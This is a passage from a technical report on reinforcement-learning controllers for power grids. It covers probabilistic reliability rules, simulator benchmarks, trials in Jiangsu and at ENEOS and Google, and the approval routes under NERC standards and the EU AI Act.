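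Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, set out its own method in 2026 and plans to use it from advance planning to real-time operation. The method creates many possible patterns of generation and demand that preserve the correlations between them, so that a sunny day, for instance, raises solar output in many places at once. It estimates failure probabilities from six years of failure and maintenance data, with separate rates for lines in different regions. For each pattern and failure, it simulates any cascade and scores the result for overloads, voltage problems, lost supply and cases where the power flow has no solution. A traffic-light display shows the total risk.

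Swissgrid tested the probabilistic method on a real case in which it had planned to take equipment out of service. The usual deterministic check, based on one forecast, found no problem, but congestion appeared in real time and Swissgrid had to cancel the work. The probabilistic method would have flagged the plan as insecure in advance because it considered more than one forecast. It was the stricter check in this case, but one case chosen with hindsight cannot show how often it would raise false alarms.

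### Licence changes at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets reactor owners use much smaller probabilities to justify a change to a plant's licence. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998 and revised for the third time in 2018, focuses on the frequency of reactor core damage. The NRC generally considers an increase of less than one in a million per reactor per year very small. It may accept an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total is below one in 10,000. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

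Suppose an owner wants to be allowed 14 days instead of three to repair an emergency pump. If the probability of core damage is higher by three in 100,000 per year while the pump is out of service, and the owner uses the extra 11 days once a year, the average increase is 0.00003 × 11/365, or about 0.9 in a million per year, which is just within the lower limit.

The calculation alone is not enough for approval. The change must comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption, keep several independent layers of protection, and preserve adequate safety margins. The owner must also monitor the change's effects, the step that WECC's process lacked.

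Nobody could demonstrate an accident rate below one in a million reactor-years from operating experience, since doing so at 95 per cent confidence would take three million reactor-years without an accident. Engineers instead build a model of the plant from the failure rates of its parts. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Most of these parts have long service records. A neural network has no parts with their own failure rates, so engineers would have to model it as a single component, and its developer would need direct evidence of how often it fails.

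### Outside events and wrong decisions

| Rule | Threshold | What the probability describes | What protects the system if the figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western paired lines | 30 years, or 300 with a cascade | Joint outages of two lines | NERC's own requirements |
| Belgian reserves | 99 per cent of the time | Imbalances and equipment failures | Cover for the largest single loss, a historical minimum and emergency measures |
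| EU risk assessment | Not yet set | Equipment failures and their consequences | The N-1 rule |
| Nuclear licence changes | One in a million a year, or one in 100,000 under stricter conditions | Core damage | Layers of protection and safety margins |

None of these rules allows a controller to make wrong decisions at a stated rate without another safeguard. The western rule did not cover such errors, since Beshir excluded outages caused by failures of remedial action schemes or protective relays and left them to other WECC groups. Elia's reserve calculation comes closest, because its result depends on how well a learned program predicts. But the program only sets how much reserve to buy a day ahead, and the minimum levels limit the damage from a bad prediction.

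Records of outside events also stay useful longer than records of a policy's wrong decisions. Lightning strikes many similar lines over many years, so engineers can pool the records and use them for some time. A policy's mistakes depend on its weights, so its record loses most of its value once the developer retrains the policy.

A developer can sometimes convert one kind of probability into the other. Suppose a verifier proves that the faulty inverter from the section on grid codes trips wrongly only when the voltage falls to between 32.5 and 37.5 per cent of normal. The inverter's failure rate is then the rate of such dips. Engineers need the proof to know which dips to count, but they can then estimate the rate from fault records at many sites. If such dips occurred at a plant less than once in 30 years, its owner would have the kind of evidence that WECC used to accept.

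The rate would also have to cover every plant that uses the same policy. If 100 plants in different places each experience such a dip once in 30 years, there will be about three wrong trips a year.

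## Learned controllers in trials and in service

Developers of learned grid controllers mostly have evidence from simulations, whereas the owners of paired lines in the West could usually draw on ten years of outage records. One Chinese utility has run a learned controller on live data in its control centre, but the most independent learned controllers work outside the grid, in a chemical plant and in data centres, where nobody approves each action.

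### Six competitions in a simulator

The Learning to Run a Power Network competition had six editions between 2019 and 2023, according to van der Sar and colleagues. Entrants submit an agent, a program that chooses actions by itself. The agent can switch lines and regroup connections inside substations, and in some editions it can also redispatch generators. A run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes disconnected, so an agent does well mainly by keeping the grid running.

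*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes how the leading methods changed. The top agent of 2019 combined reinforcement learning with imitation. Later top agents trained on gradually harder cases, or searched through simulated sequences of actions before choosing one.

System operators have also taken part in the research. Viebahn, who worked at the Dutch system operator TenneT, co-wrote *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020). The paper describes an agent trained on a single well-chosen scenario for a 14-node grid. The agent then ran the grid for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios, which is impressive after so little training, but a grid that failed in 3.5 per cent of weeks would fail nearly twice a year.

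Results also look better or worse depending on what researchers count. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), the best agent completed 96.7 per cent of test runs and survived 99.3 per cent of time steps. An agent could get both figures by completing 29 runs out of 30 and collapsing about four-fifths of the way through the other. The failed run lowers the second figure less because the steps before the collapse still count as survived.

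In the same study, one agent completed 92.4 per cent of runs, up from 86.7, when it also received factors that predict how much of a lost line's flow each remaining line will pick up. Two other measures of how power spreads through the network did not improve the best agent.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, has continued this work. Its papers include *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). In the project's competition, agents have to run a 118-node grid with 186 lines for a week in five-minute steps. The set of credible line failures contains 22 of those lines.

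*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes one of the top five entries, which relied mainly on simulating possible actions a short time ahead. Its developers also trained models to predict which actions would keep the grid running 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that kept the grid running and one that did not, the models ranked the better one higher only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The paper notes that this result applies to the models and data it tested, not to learned control in general.

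The entry also had a fault that appeared only on the organisers' computers. In the developers' tests, the program recalculated the factors it used to predict power flows whenever the network's layout changed. On the competition platform, it read the layout from a copy that the platform never updated, so it kept using the factors for the original network. A controller in a real control room could have the same problem if its connection to the state estimator were wrong, even if it had performed well in the simulator.

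### A simulated month on larger grids

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that makes such agents easier to compare. Staff from RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany helped write the paper. Each agent has to run a grid for a month. The table shows the average share of the month that the best agents kept the grid running when they could choose among 50 changes to the network's layout.

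| Grid | Best agent without fixed rules | Best agent with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 7% | 28% |

The fixed rules come from human practice. One is to leave the grid alone while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. The other is to use those periods to restore the original layout, one substation at a time.

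Agents that adjusted generators instead of the layout survived at most 25 per cent of the month on any of these grids. All these figures probably understate what current methods can do, because Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms and stopped data collection after 48 hours. The agents with fixed rules completed fewer training steps in that time because checking the rules takes computation.

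The 36-substation grid has 59 lines, as does the larger grid in the 2026 test of a shielded agent. If they are the same grid, the plain agent may have survived every run in that test because the test lasted only 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. A month has more than 8,000 steps.

An agent could get a perfect survival score without following the N-1 rule. If the three lines to the city carry 70 MW each, they are at 70 per cent of capacity, so the agent does nothing under the first fixed rule. Losing any one line would then push the other two to 105 MW, above their capacity. The first fixed rule raised the score on the 14-substation grid from 74 to 99 per cent, but it keeps the agent from acting in a situation that the N-1 rule is meant to prevent.

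The simulator also allows a line to stay overloaded for two steps before disconnecting it, so an agent can survive the whole month with repeated overloads of up to ten minutes. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that real operators do everything they can to prevent such overloads. They want future versions to test each possible single failure, or to let an adversary choose the failures, instead of drawing outages at random.

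The benchmark experiments included adding safety limits to the training objective. One version penalised unmet demand and splits in the network, and the other penalised overloaded lines. The agent performed poorly even on the 14-substation grid and often exceeded the limits. Its overloads were worse than those of agents trained without the limits, perhaps because the penalties made it harder to learn any useful policy. So far, the benchmark results support external checks more than safety learned through penalties.

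### When a line goes out of service

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) had earlier reported that agents on the competition's grids struggled to adapt when lines were disconnected, a failure that in real life would lead to a blackout. The researchers trained a second program to find damaging disconnections and then used it to train the agents. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent on a 14-node grid while a program perturbed its observations. The agent survived for about 95 per cent as long as it did without interference.

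The most encouraging results come from *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained a voltage controller on the network model of ISO New England, the system operator for six north-eastern states. They reduced the model from about 21,000 nodes to 1,200 by merging those connected only by circuit breakers. The work took place entirely in simulation, so no operator had to authorise any action or provide a fallback.

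The controller trained on 20 selected outages, some of which removed two items at once. In 5,000 test cases with ten new outages, it corrected every voltage violation in a single step. This shows that a learned controller can still work when the network's layout changes.

The 5,000 tests contain only ten different outages. If the tests were independent, 5,000 without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.06 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the formula in the section on statistical certificates. Ten clean results from a random sample of outages would leave open the possibility that the controller mishandles up to 26 per cent of the others. Shi and colleagues picked these ten for variety and difficulty, so they are not a random sample.

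They also found that an outage sometimes removed the voltage violation before the controller acted. A trial that counts such cases as successes needs to report them separately, because a controller that did nothing would also have passed.

Shi and colleagues trained controllers for a smaller grid of 200 nodes on models in which every line's impedance was wrong by up to 20 per cent, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still kept voltages within limits, although power losses were somewhat higher. This is useful evidence about voltage control but not about line overloads, because the reward did not include line loadings. An error of 20 per cent on one of the three lines to the city could still cause the 109 MW overload described earlier.

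Another test concerned equipment wear. Without an incentive to limit its actions, the controller moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. When Shi and colleagues rewarded it for leaving equipment alone, it made fewer adjustments. An operator would probably have noticed the excessive adjustments quickly in service, but a score based only on voltages would not have shown them.

### Emergency control in seconds

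HADREC, a project of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, worked on a learned controller for grid events too fast for most human decisions. The controller could disconnect customers to prevent voltage collapse, or disconnect generators to keep the rest of the grid stable. The project ran from 2019 to 2022 with public research funding. Its partners were Google, the software company V&R Energy and PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states.

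Speed is the main argument for using a learned controller in this case. *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) puts the time available for a decision at under five seconds. On a 300-node grid, the learned controller took 0.7 seconds, while a conventional method that used a model to calculate the best response took 63.3 seconds. The learned controller needed about five minutes to adapt to new operating conditions, but it could do this before an emergency.

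The largest test used a synthetic model of the Texas grid. The learned controller was trained on faults of one duration at 140 locations, then tested in 56,000 scenarios covering 280 locations and four durations. It scored higher than conventional load shedding in 99.7 per cent of the test scenarios and disconnected 26 per cent less demand on average. It did not score higher in the remaining 170 or so. A reviewer of remedial action schemes would want to see those cases first, since it is impossible to tell from the average whether any of them ended in a collapse.

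The team then used PacifiCorp's models and data to demonstrate the controller on a grid of about 20,000 nodes. In one simulated event, existing protection disconnected eight generators with a total output of 1 GW, while the learned controller disconnected one generator of 300 MW. The project's headline claim of a 70 per cent reduction comes from this comparison. The learned controller also responded about 20 per cent faster.

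Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes tests and demonstrations but no live operation, and lists no follow-on funding. The team did connect the controller to V&R Energy's commercial software and published the code.

HADREC has a fallback that would be relevant to a regulatory review. A program chooses between the learned controller and conventional rules according to grid conditions. The team tested the fallback on 110 operating cases for the Texas model, including 20 extreme faults, and later on the western grid. The fallback resembles the backup relay proposed in the section on remedial action schemes, but that relay responds to a measurable overload. HADREC's program has to predict when the learned controller will be unreliable, so it is harder to verify.

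The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) presented HADREC as a decision-support tool for operators. But an operator could not read, judge and approve a recommendation within a five-second deadline, so the controller would have to act automatically to deliver its benefit. If it disconnected customers or generators on the bulk grid from a central location, its owner would probably need to have it approved as a remedial action scheme.

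### AI in the control room that does not control the grid

GridOptions, the advisory tool described in the background section, offers only the mode that Leyli-abadi and colleagues call "AI-assisted full human control", so the fallback is the operators' own judgement. The tool's use in a control room shows that operators will accept computer-generated options, but it is not evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can run a grid, because an advisory tool can produce its options by other means.

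*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software that lets a language model choose and start grid simulations and summarise the results for engineers. Conventional simulation software calculates the flows. The paper presents this as a first step and a testbed, and treats human oversight as a requirement.

Accounts of AI on the grid often discuss forecasts alongside controllers. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists examples of AI that the power industry has used, including forecasts of solar and wind output and a tool that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. An error in a wind forecast can lead an operator to a bad decision, but the forecast does not operate any equipment.

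The same list includes a Siemens product that automatically adjusts parts of a grid as loads and generators change. It is closer to a learned controller because it replaces manual adjustments. But software can act automatically without having learned its decision rule, and the product's description does not mention reinforcement learning.

Most of the machine-learning methods that researchers had proposed for power systems were not in use, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues. The reasons they cite include a lack of testing under adverse conditions, constant changes to the network's layout and too little data on rare events. They particularly mention a shortage of data for modelling remedial action schemes. In their view, control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take over manually when it fails.

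### Live data in Jiangsu

State Grid, China's largest utility, took reinforcement learning closer to real operation. Its researchers introduced a voltage-control agent called Grid Mind in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That November, they installed related software in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary, which also funded the work.

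*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial covering the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants.

1. The control centre's computer supplied a snapshot of the grid every five minutes.
2. The policy read the voltages and flows and calculated a voltage target for each power plant in under 20 milliseconds.
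3. A power-flow program, of the kind that the operators already used, calculated what those targets would do.
4. The program scored the result. The aim was to cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent while voltages stayed between 97 and 107 per cent of normal and no line exceeded its rating.

The researchers collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. The policy gave valid controls for 99.41 per cent of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6 per cent. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The policy fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five.

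Those figures mean that about 43 snapshots were left without valid controls. They may also overstate the policy's performance. The researchers made two extra copies of the data, shuffled them, and assigned 80 per cent to training and 20 per cent to testing. If all three copies went into the same pool, about 96 per cent of the test snapshots had an identical copy in the training set. Even without copies, two snapshots taken five minutes apart are usually very similar. Diao and colleagues do not make clear how much of the 99.41 per cent comes from situations new to the policy.

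The limits in the trial applied only to the grid's existing state. Neither the objective nor the score included a simulated line failure, so a snapshot could count as a success even if losing one line would have caused an overload. A conventional N-1 sweep could have detected such cases, since the control centre already had a power-flow program.

The policy also kept changing. Three training processes ran in parallel and updated it twice a week, or about 12 times in six weeks. The updates helped the policy follow changes in the grid, but they also mean that the six-week result does not describe any single version, so a reviewer could not use it as the test record for the final version.

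Diao and colleagues describe their evidence as "massive numerical simulations" in a real-time environment. They describe closed-loop control as a separate pilot, still under way in late 2020, in which the policy's commands would switch capacitors and reactors to regulate the voltage in a small zone. They report no operating hours, results or fallback for the pilot, but they list coordination with human operators among the difficulties they met.

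Other Chinese projects used real grid data without controlling the grid. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for utilities in Zhejiang province, trained agents to adjust line flows in planning studies of future conditions. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 120,000 snapshots of the East China grid, which has 579 generators. Its agents took less than 20 milliseconds per decision in numerical experiments.

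### Closed loop in a chemical plant and in data centres

The longest publicly documented runs are in other industries. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a distillation column for 35 consecutive days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Staff had been adjusting the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked. The policy had to keep the product within its quality limits while making the best use of waste heat.

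In March 2023 the two companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after about a year of use. They reported that the controller used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The plant's owner could make this decision itself, and its staff already knew how to run the column by hand if the controller failed.

In 2018, Google gave AI direct control of cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the program picked the best settings that met safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings again before applying them. Staff could switch to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

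That system combined learned predictions with optimisation, unlike a policy that maps measurements directly to actions. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later tested what they described as a reinforcement learning system at two commercial facilities, where it saved about 9 and 13 per cent.

These cases show that owners will give a learned controller real authority if they can check its actions and take over in time. A bad decision in these settings can spoil a batch of chemicals or overheat a room of servers, but the damage stays inside one site. This makes it easier to contain than a bad decision on a transmission grid, which can affect other companies' equipment within seconds.

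Staff may also find it harder to take over from a learned controller on a grid. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that automatic generation control often suspends itself after a bad measurement, and staff then fall back on dispatching power stations manually. They add that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. If a learned controller did the routine work, staff would have less practice at the job they were supposed to take over.

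### Operating hours, rare events and approvals

| Project | Highest level of authority reported | Fallback | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO New England model | Simulation | Not needed | None |
| HADREC | Simulation with a utility's data | Conventional rules | None |
| Jiangsu | Commands calculated from live data, with a closed-loop pilot under way | None described | Results for six weeks, none from the pilot |
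| ENEOS Materials | Closed loop | Manual control of the valves | 35 days, then formal adoption after about a year |
| Google cooling, 2018 | Closed loop | A second check on site and conventional control | Continuous use from 2018 |

The 7,249 snapshots from Jiangsu represent about 604 hours of operation and contain very few of the events that reliability rules address. If each of the 100 lines failed once in ten years, the city would have ten line failures a year, and there would be an even chance that none occurred during those 604 hours.

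At ten failures a year, a developer would need about 30 years to collect the 299 failures required to show that the policy mishandles fewer than 1 per cent of them, and the policy would have to stay the same and make no mistakes throughout. Similarly, if nothing went wrong in the chemical plant's 35 days, the record shows only that the mean time between failures is at least 12 days, at 95 per cent confidence. A full year without a failure would raise this minimum to about four months.

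Developers therefore have to learn about rare events from simulations, and HADREC's 56,000 scenarios are far more than any grid could supply in service. None of the grid projects provides a comparison between simulated results and the same controller's behaviour in real emergencies.

None of the grid projects reports an approval under a reliability standard, and most did not need one because they only ran simulations. Belgium's regulator approved Elia's learned method for sizing reserves, but that method does not control any equipment. The industrial controllers operate under their owners' authority, so their adoption sets a precedent more for engineering practice than for grid regulation.

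An operator could collect better evidence without giving a controller any authority. The controller would receive live data and propose actions, and the control room would log each proposal and test it with a full N-1 sweep, but not carry it out. At one proposal every five minutes, a year would produce 105,120 checked proposals. Engineers could also simulate line failures from each recorded state to see how the controller would respond.

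This would test the controller on a real network, with real measurement errors and layout changes. But every proposal would start from a state that the human operators had chosen, so the records would not cover the distribution shift that the controller's own actions could cause. An operator would have to extend the controller's authority gradually, perhaps starting with a few substations, and keep running the sweep at each stage.

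## What regulators have said, and how a standard could be changed

Most of what energy regulators have published about AI is non-binding advice. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which will set binding requirements for some grid controllers from December 2027. In North America, a company that wants to rely on a learned controller has to work within the existing reliability standards or persuade the industry and FERC to change them.

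### NERC's comments and white paper

In its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy, NERC listed voltage control, stability control, power-flow control and load frequency control among the grid tasks that AI could improve. It also suggested that AI could adjust protection settings that people now change by hand, and help less experienced operators do the work of senior ones.

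NERC called this view preliminary and had little evidence for it. It drew up the list from public material, including slides from 2016 and some AI-generated text. The comments mention risks only briefly and do not explain how a company could show that an AI voltage controller complied with a standard.

NERC was more cautious in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, where it said that the operator should have the final input on actions that AI generates. The paper also included an industry survey, which can show which tools companies use but not how those tools would behave after a rare failure.

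The white paper is advice, so NERC could not penalise a company merely for letting a controller act without an operator's approval. However, the paper's view that an operator should approve such actions fits NERC's legal definition of a System Operator as an individual, and a reliability coordinator reviewing a learned remedial action scheme could cite the paper as a reason for caution.

An operator can easily give final input when a controller proposes a 10 MW shift every five minutes. With emergency load shedding, the operator can give that input only beforehand, by deciding when to arm the controller and how many blocks of customers it may disconnect.

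### Ofgem and the cyber security agencies

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. The guidance covers governance, risk and staff competence, and asks companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use. It creates no new obligations, but network companies' licence and safety duties still apply when they use AI. Ofgem does not set a maximum failure rate for controllers, so developers cannot use the guidance to determine whether a controller is reliable enough.

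In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany and other countries issued joint guidance, also advisory, on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the AI they use, check that it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fail-safe in place.

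The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they think almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to regulate voltage is a different kind of program, with a fixed set of inputs and outputs, but the advice on fail-safes still applies to it. A stored remedy or a conventional backup relay would be one way to follow that advice.

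### When the AI Act covers a grid controller

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing and operating certain infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A trained policy easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, but it is less clear which grid controllers are safety components.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a component qualifies if it either performs a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety or property if it failed. A recital describes a narrower category of systems, those that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles.

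| Use of the learned controller | Is it a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting customers to prevent voltage collapse | Very likely | It protects the grid, which runs without it on ordinary days |
| Redispatch in closed loop to cut fuel costs | Arguable | Its purpose is economic, but a bad action could overload lines |
| Frequency control | Arguable | A failure is dangerous, but the grid cannot function without frequency control |
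| Proposing options to an operator | Arguable | The operator decides, but may come to rely on the proposals |
| Forecasting wind output for the next day | Probably not | It does not act on equipment, and reserves cover forecast errors |

Under the recital, the grid's dependence on a frequency controller is, oddly, a reason to exclude the controller. A provider would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the second test in the article concerns only the danger from a failure.

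The Act also exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm, such as only preparing material for a person to assess. The provider must document why the exemption applies. An advisory tool might qualify if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, but a tool that ranks redispatch plans for a busy operator is meant to influence them.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include grid control. For AI in products that already fall under listed EU product laws, such as machinery, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. A controller already in service by 2 December 2027 generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

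### The evidence the Act would demand

The provider of a high-risk controller would need:

- a process for managing risks throughout the system's life;
- training and test data that suit the purpose and the place of use;
- technical documentation and automatic logs;
- instructions that state the system's accuracy and its known limits;
- a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it;
- suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security.

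A system operator that develops a controller for its own use is both the provider and the user, so it has both sets of duties. As the user, it must assign oversight to trained people and keep the logs for at least six months.

The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This requirement is legally binding and calls for statistical evidence, so a certificate with a violation budget α and confidence 1 − δ would fit it well. The Act lets providers choose the threshold, though European standards bodies may supply more detail.

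Meeting such a threshold does not satisfy the N-1 rule in Regulation 2017/1485, which applies separately. If a provider promised that 99 per cent of a controller's proposals would pass a full N-1 sweep, and testing confirmed it, the provider would have met its threshold under the AI Act, but the system operator would still have to stop the other 1 per cent.

The Act requires a way to stop the system and bring it to a safe state, which also needs care on a grid. If the three lines carry 210 MW and the controller stops halfway through a correction, the flow may stay above 200 MW. A stop button is useful here only if a conventional program or the control-room staff can finish the correction.

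For this category of use, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. This is a lighter check than for a German inverter, which needs a certificate from an accredited certifier. However, the authorities would become involved quickly after a serious incident, because a provider generally has two days to report one that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

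The Act also makes retraining easier than PRC-012-2 does, which requires another review of a modified remedial action scheme. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment does not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe in advance a monthly retraining procedure and the tests that each new version must pass. Belgium's regulator took a similar approach when it approved Elia's method for sizing reserves.

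### Five routes to acceptance in North America

The routes below run from the least effort to the most.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Use under existing text, with a full check | The operator, subject to audit | Nothing in the standard |
| Implementation guidance | NERC endorses an industry proposal | The accepted ways to comply |
| Field test | A technical committee, the Standards Committee and NERC's compliance staff | Some duties, for the participants and for a limited time |
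| Regional variance | The region or the wider industry, then NERC's board and FERC | A requirement, in one area |
| New or amended standard | The industry, NERC's board and FERC | The requirement itself |

The operator can already take the first route, in which a full N-1 sweep tests every proposal, but must keep records showing that the checks took place.

Auditors might look at only some of those records. In comments to the Department of Energy, NERC said that more than 1,800 companies keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards, and that NERC and the regional entities review this evidence in full or by sampling. If 1 per cent of a controller's logged actions broke a rule, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no violations. Enforcement of a deterministic rule can therefore depend on statistics. The undetected actions would still be violations,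 and an investigation after a blackout could find them.

### Guidance and interpretations

Implementation guidance gives examples of how to comply with a standard. Industry groups write it, and NERC endorses the examples it accepts. In conference slides, NPCC (2022), the regional entity for the Northeast, listed approved implementation guidance among the governing documents for compliance, alongside the standards and regulators' orders. Other advice has less weight. For example, MRO's *MOD-025-2 Standard Application Guide* says it is non-binding, although experts from companies in the region wrote it.

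Guidance could be most useful for audited screening. Because TOP-001 does not prescribe a method, an industry group could propose Manoharan's audited screen as an improvement on the usual linear screen for choosing which outages get a full check. NERC could endorse this without accepting that 5 per cent of the skipped outages may be unsafe. The operator would still be responsible if a skipped outage led to a breach.

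A company that finds a requirement unclear can also ask for a formal interpretation. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) allows an interpretation to explain the words of a requirement, but not to change its scope or approve a particular way of complying. A request asking whether a person has to carry out the real-time assessment could be valid if it concerned the words of a requirement, but one asking whether a certificate with α = 0.01 satisfies TOP-001 would fail because it seeks approval for a way of complying. The industry votes on interpretations the same way it votes on standards, so this route may not save much time.

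### What a field test can and cannot excuse

A field test lets NERC try out an idea before it becomes a requirement. Only a team working on a proposed standard can start one, so a developer with a promising controller would first need a standards project. NERC sets out the procedure:

1. The drafting team writes a test plan and a schedule, and identifies any rules that participants might be unable to follow.
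2. One of NERC's technical committees decides whether the plan is technically adequate.
3. The Standards Committee, which manages the drafting process, approves the schedule and the plan for progress reports.
4. NERC's compliance staff decide whether to grant waivers to companies that would be unable to comply because they are taking part.
5. The team runs the test and publishes the results. If the test puts the grid at risk, NERC or the technical committee must stop it, and the team needs fresh approval to resume.

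Participation in field tests is voluntary, and most projects don't have one. When a project does, the results can be used to set a numerical threshold in the standard. A recent example is CIP-002-8, a cyber security standard that sorts control centres by importance. According to a FERC notice in the Federal Register, NERC used field test results to set a threshold of 6,000 for the total weighted value of the transmission lines that a control centre monitors and controls.

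Many useful tests of a learned controller would need no waiver. If ten control rooms only logged and checked a controller's proposals, as the previous section suggested, they would remain compliant. A waiver would matter if they relied on a certificate instead of checking some outages, and therefore could not comply. It would protect them from a penalty under the waived requirement, but it would not protect the grid if one of the unchecked outages happened.

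A test of this size would also leave much uncertainty about rare failures. Ten control rooms produce more than a million proposals in a year, but only 520 independent tests if each week in each control room counts as one. A year with no bad weeks would then show, at 95 per cent confidence, that each control room would have at most about one bad week every three years on average. This bound holds only if every control room used the same policy all year and faced conditions independent of the others.

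### A variance for one region

A variance is an approved alternative way to achieve a requirement's reliability purpose. NERC allows companies to seek one if a physical or operational difference, such as a conflict with an approved tariff, prevents them from complying with the requirement as written. Applicants would have to show that something about their grid made the ordinary method unworkable, so wanting to use a cheaper or more capable controller would not be enough.

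A region that covers a whole interconnection, meaning a grid whose generators all run in step, can develop a variance through its own process. NERC then presumes that the variance is reasonable unless someone shows otherwise. The West and Texas are both such regions. A variance for a smaller area goes through the same process as a continent-wide standard.

The western exception for paired lines shows that a region can persuade the national bodies to accept a provision based on probability. Western companies seeking a similar provision for a learned policy would need to explain why a rate of wrong decisions should be treated like a rate of outside events.

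### From a request to FERC's approval

Anyone may propose a new standard or a change to an existing one. The main steps in NERC's manual are as follows.

1. The proposer submits a standard authorisation request, with the expected benefits and costs and a technical basis such as a research paper.
2. The Standards Committee accepts it, rejects it, delays it or sends it back for more work. If the committee accepts it, the public has 30 days to comment.
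3. A team of industry experts drafts the standard and a plan for bringing it into force. NERC staff check that the text is clear and enforceable.
4. The industry has at least 45 days to comment and votes in the last ten. If the team then makes significant changes, it holds another round, which may be as short as 30 days.
5. A final vote confirms the result. The team can skip this step if at least 85 per cent approved the previous version and it needs no further changes.
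6. NERC's board adopts or rejects the text but cannot modify it.
7. FERC decides whether to approve the standard. Only then can NERC enforce it in the United States.

With one round of voting and a final ballot, the public periods add up to 85 days. Drafting and committee meetings usually take much longer.

A ballot passes if at least three quarters of the registered voters respond and at least two thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. NERC divides voters into segments, such as transmission owners and generators. Suppose three segments vote on a clause that accepts probabilistic certificates, and 90 of 100 transmission owners, 8 of 20 generators and all five large customers vote yes. The first two segments contribute 0.9 and 0.4, each out of 1. The third has fewer than ten voters, so its weight is 0.5 instead of 1, and it contributes the full 0.5. The clause gets 1.8 out of 2.5, or 72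 per cent, and passes. If the five customers did not vote, it would get 1.3 out of 2, or 65 per cent, and fail, although 82 per cent of the individual voters were in favour.

The text would also have to pass the enforceability check. A requirement that a controller be "99 per cent safe" would fail, because two auditors could calculate different figures from the same records. The drafters would have to specify whether the rate counted outages, decisions or hours, where the test cases came from, the confidence level and what happened after retraining.

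A proposal that improves reliability is more likely to progress than one that only saves fuel, because the request has to explain the reliability benefit. One candidate would require a stated error rate for every screen that operators use to skip full checks, whether or not the screen uses machine learning. Another would amend PRC-012-2 to let an owner retrain a scheme under a procedure that the reliability coordinator had already approved.

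### The 2026 standards for computing loads

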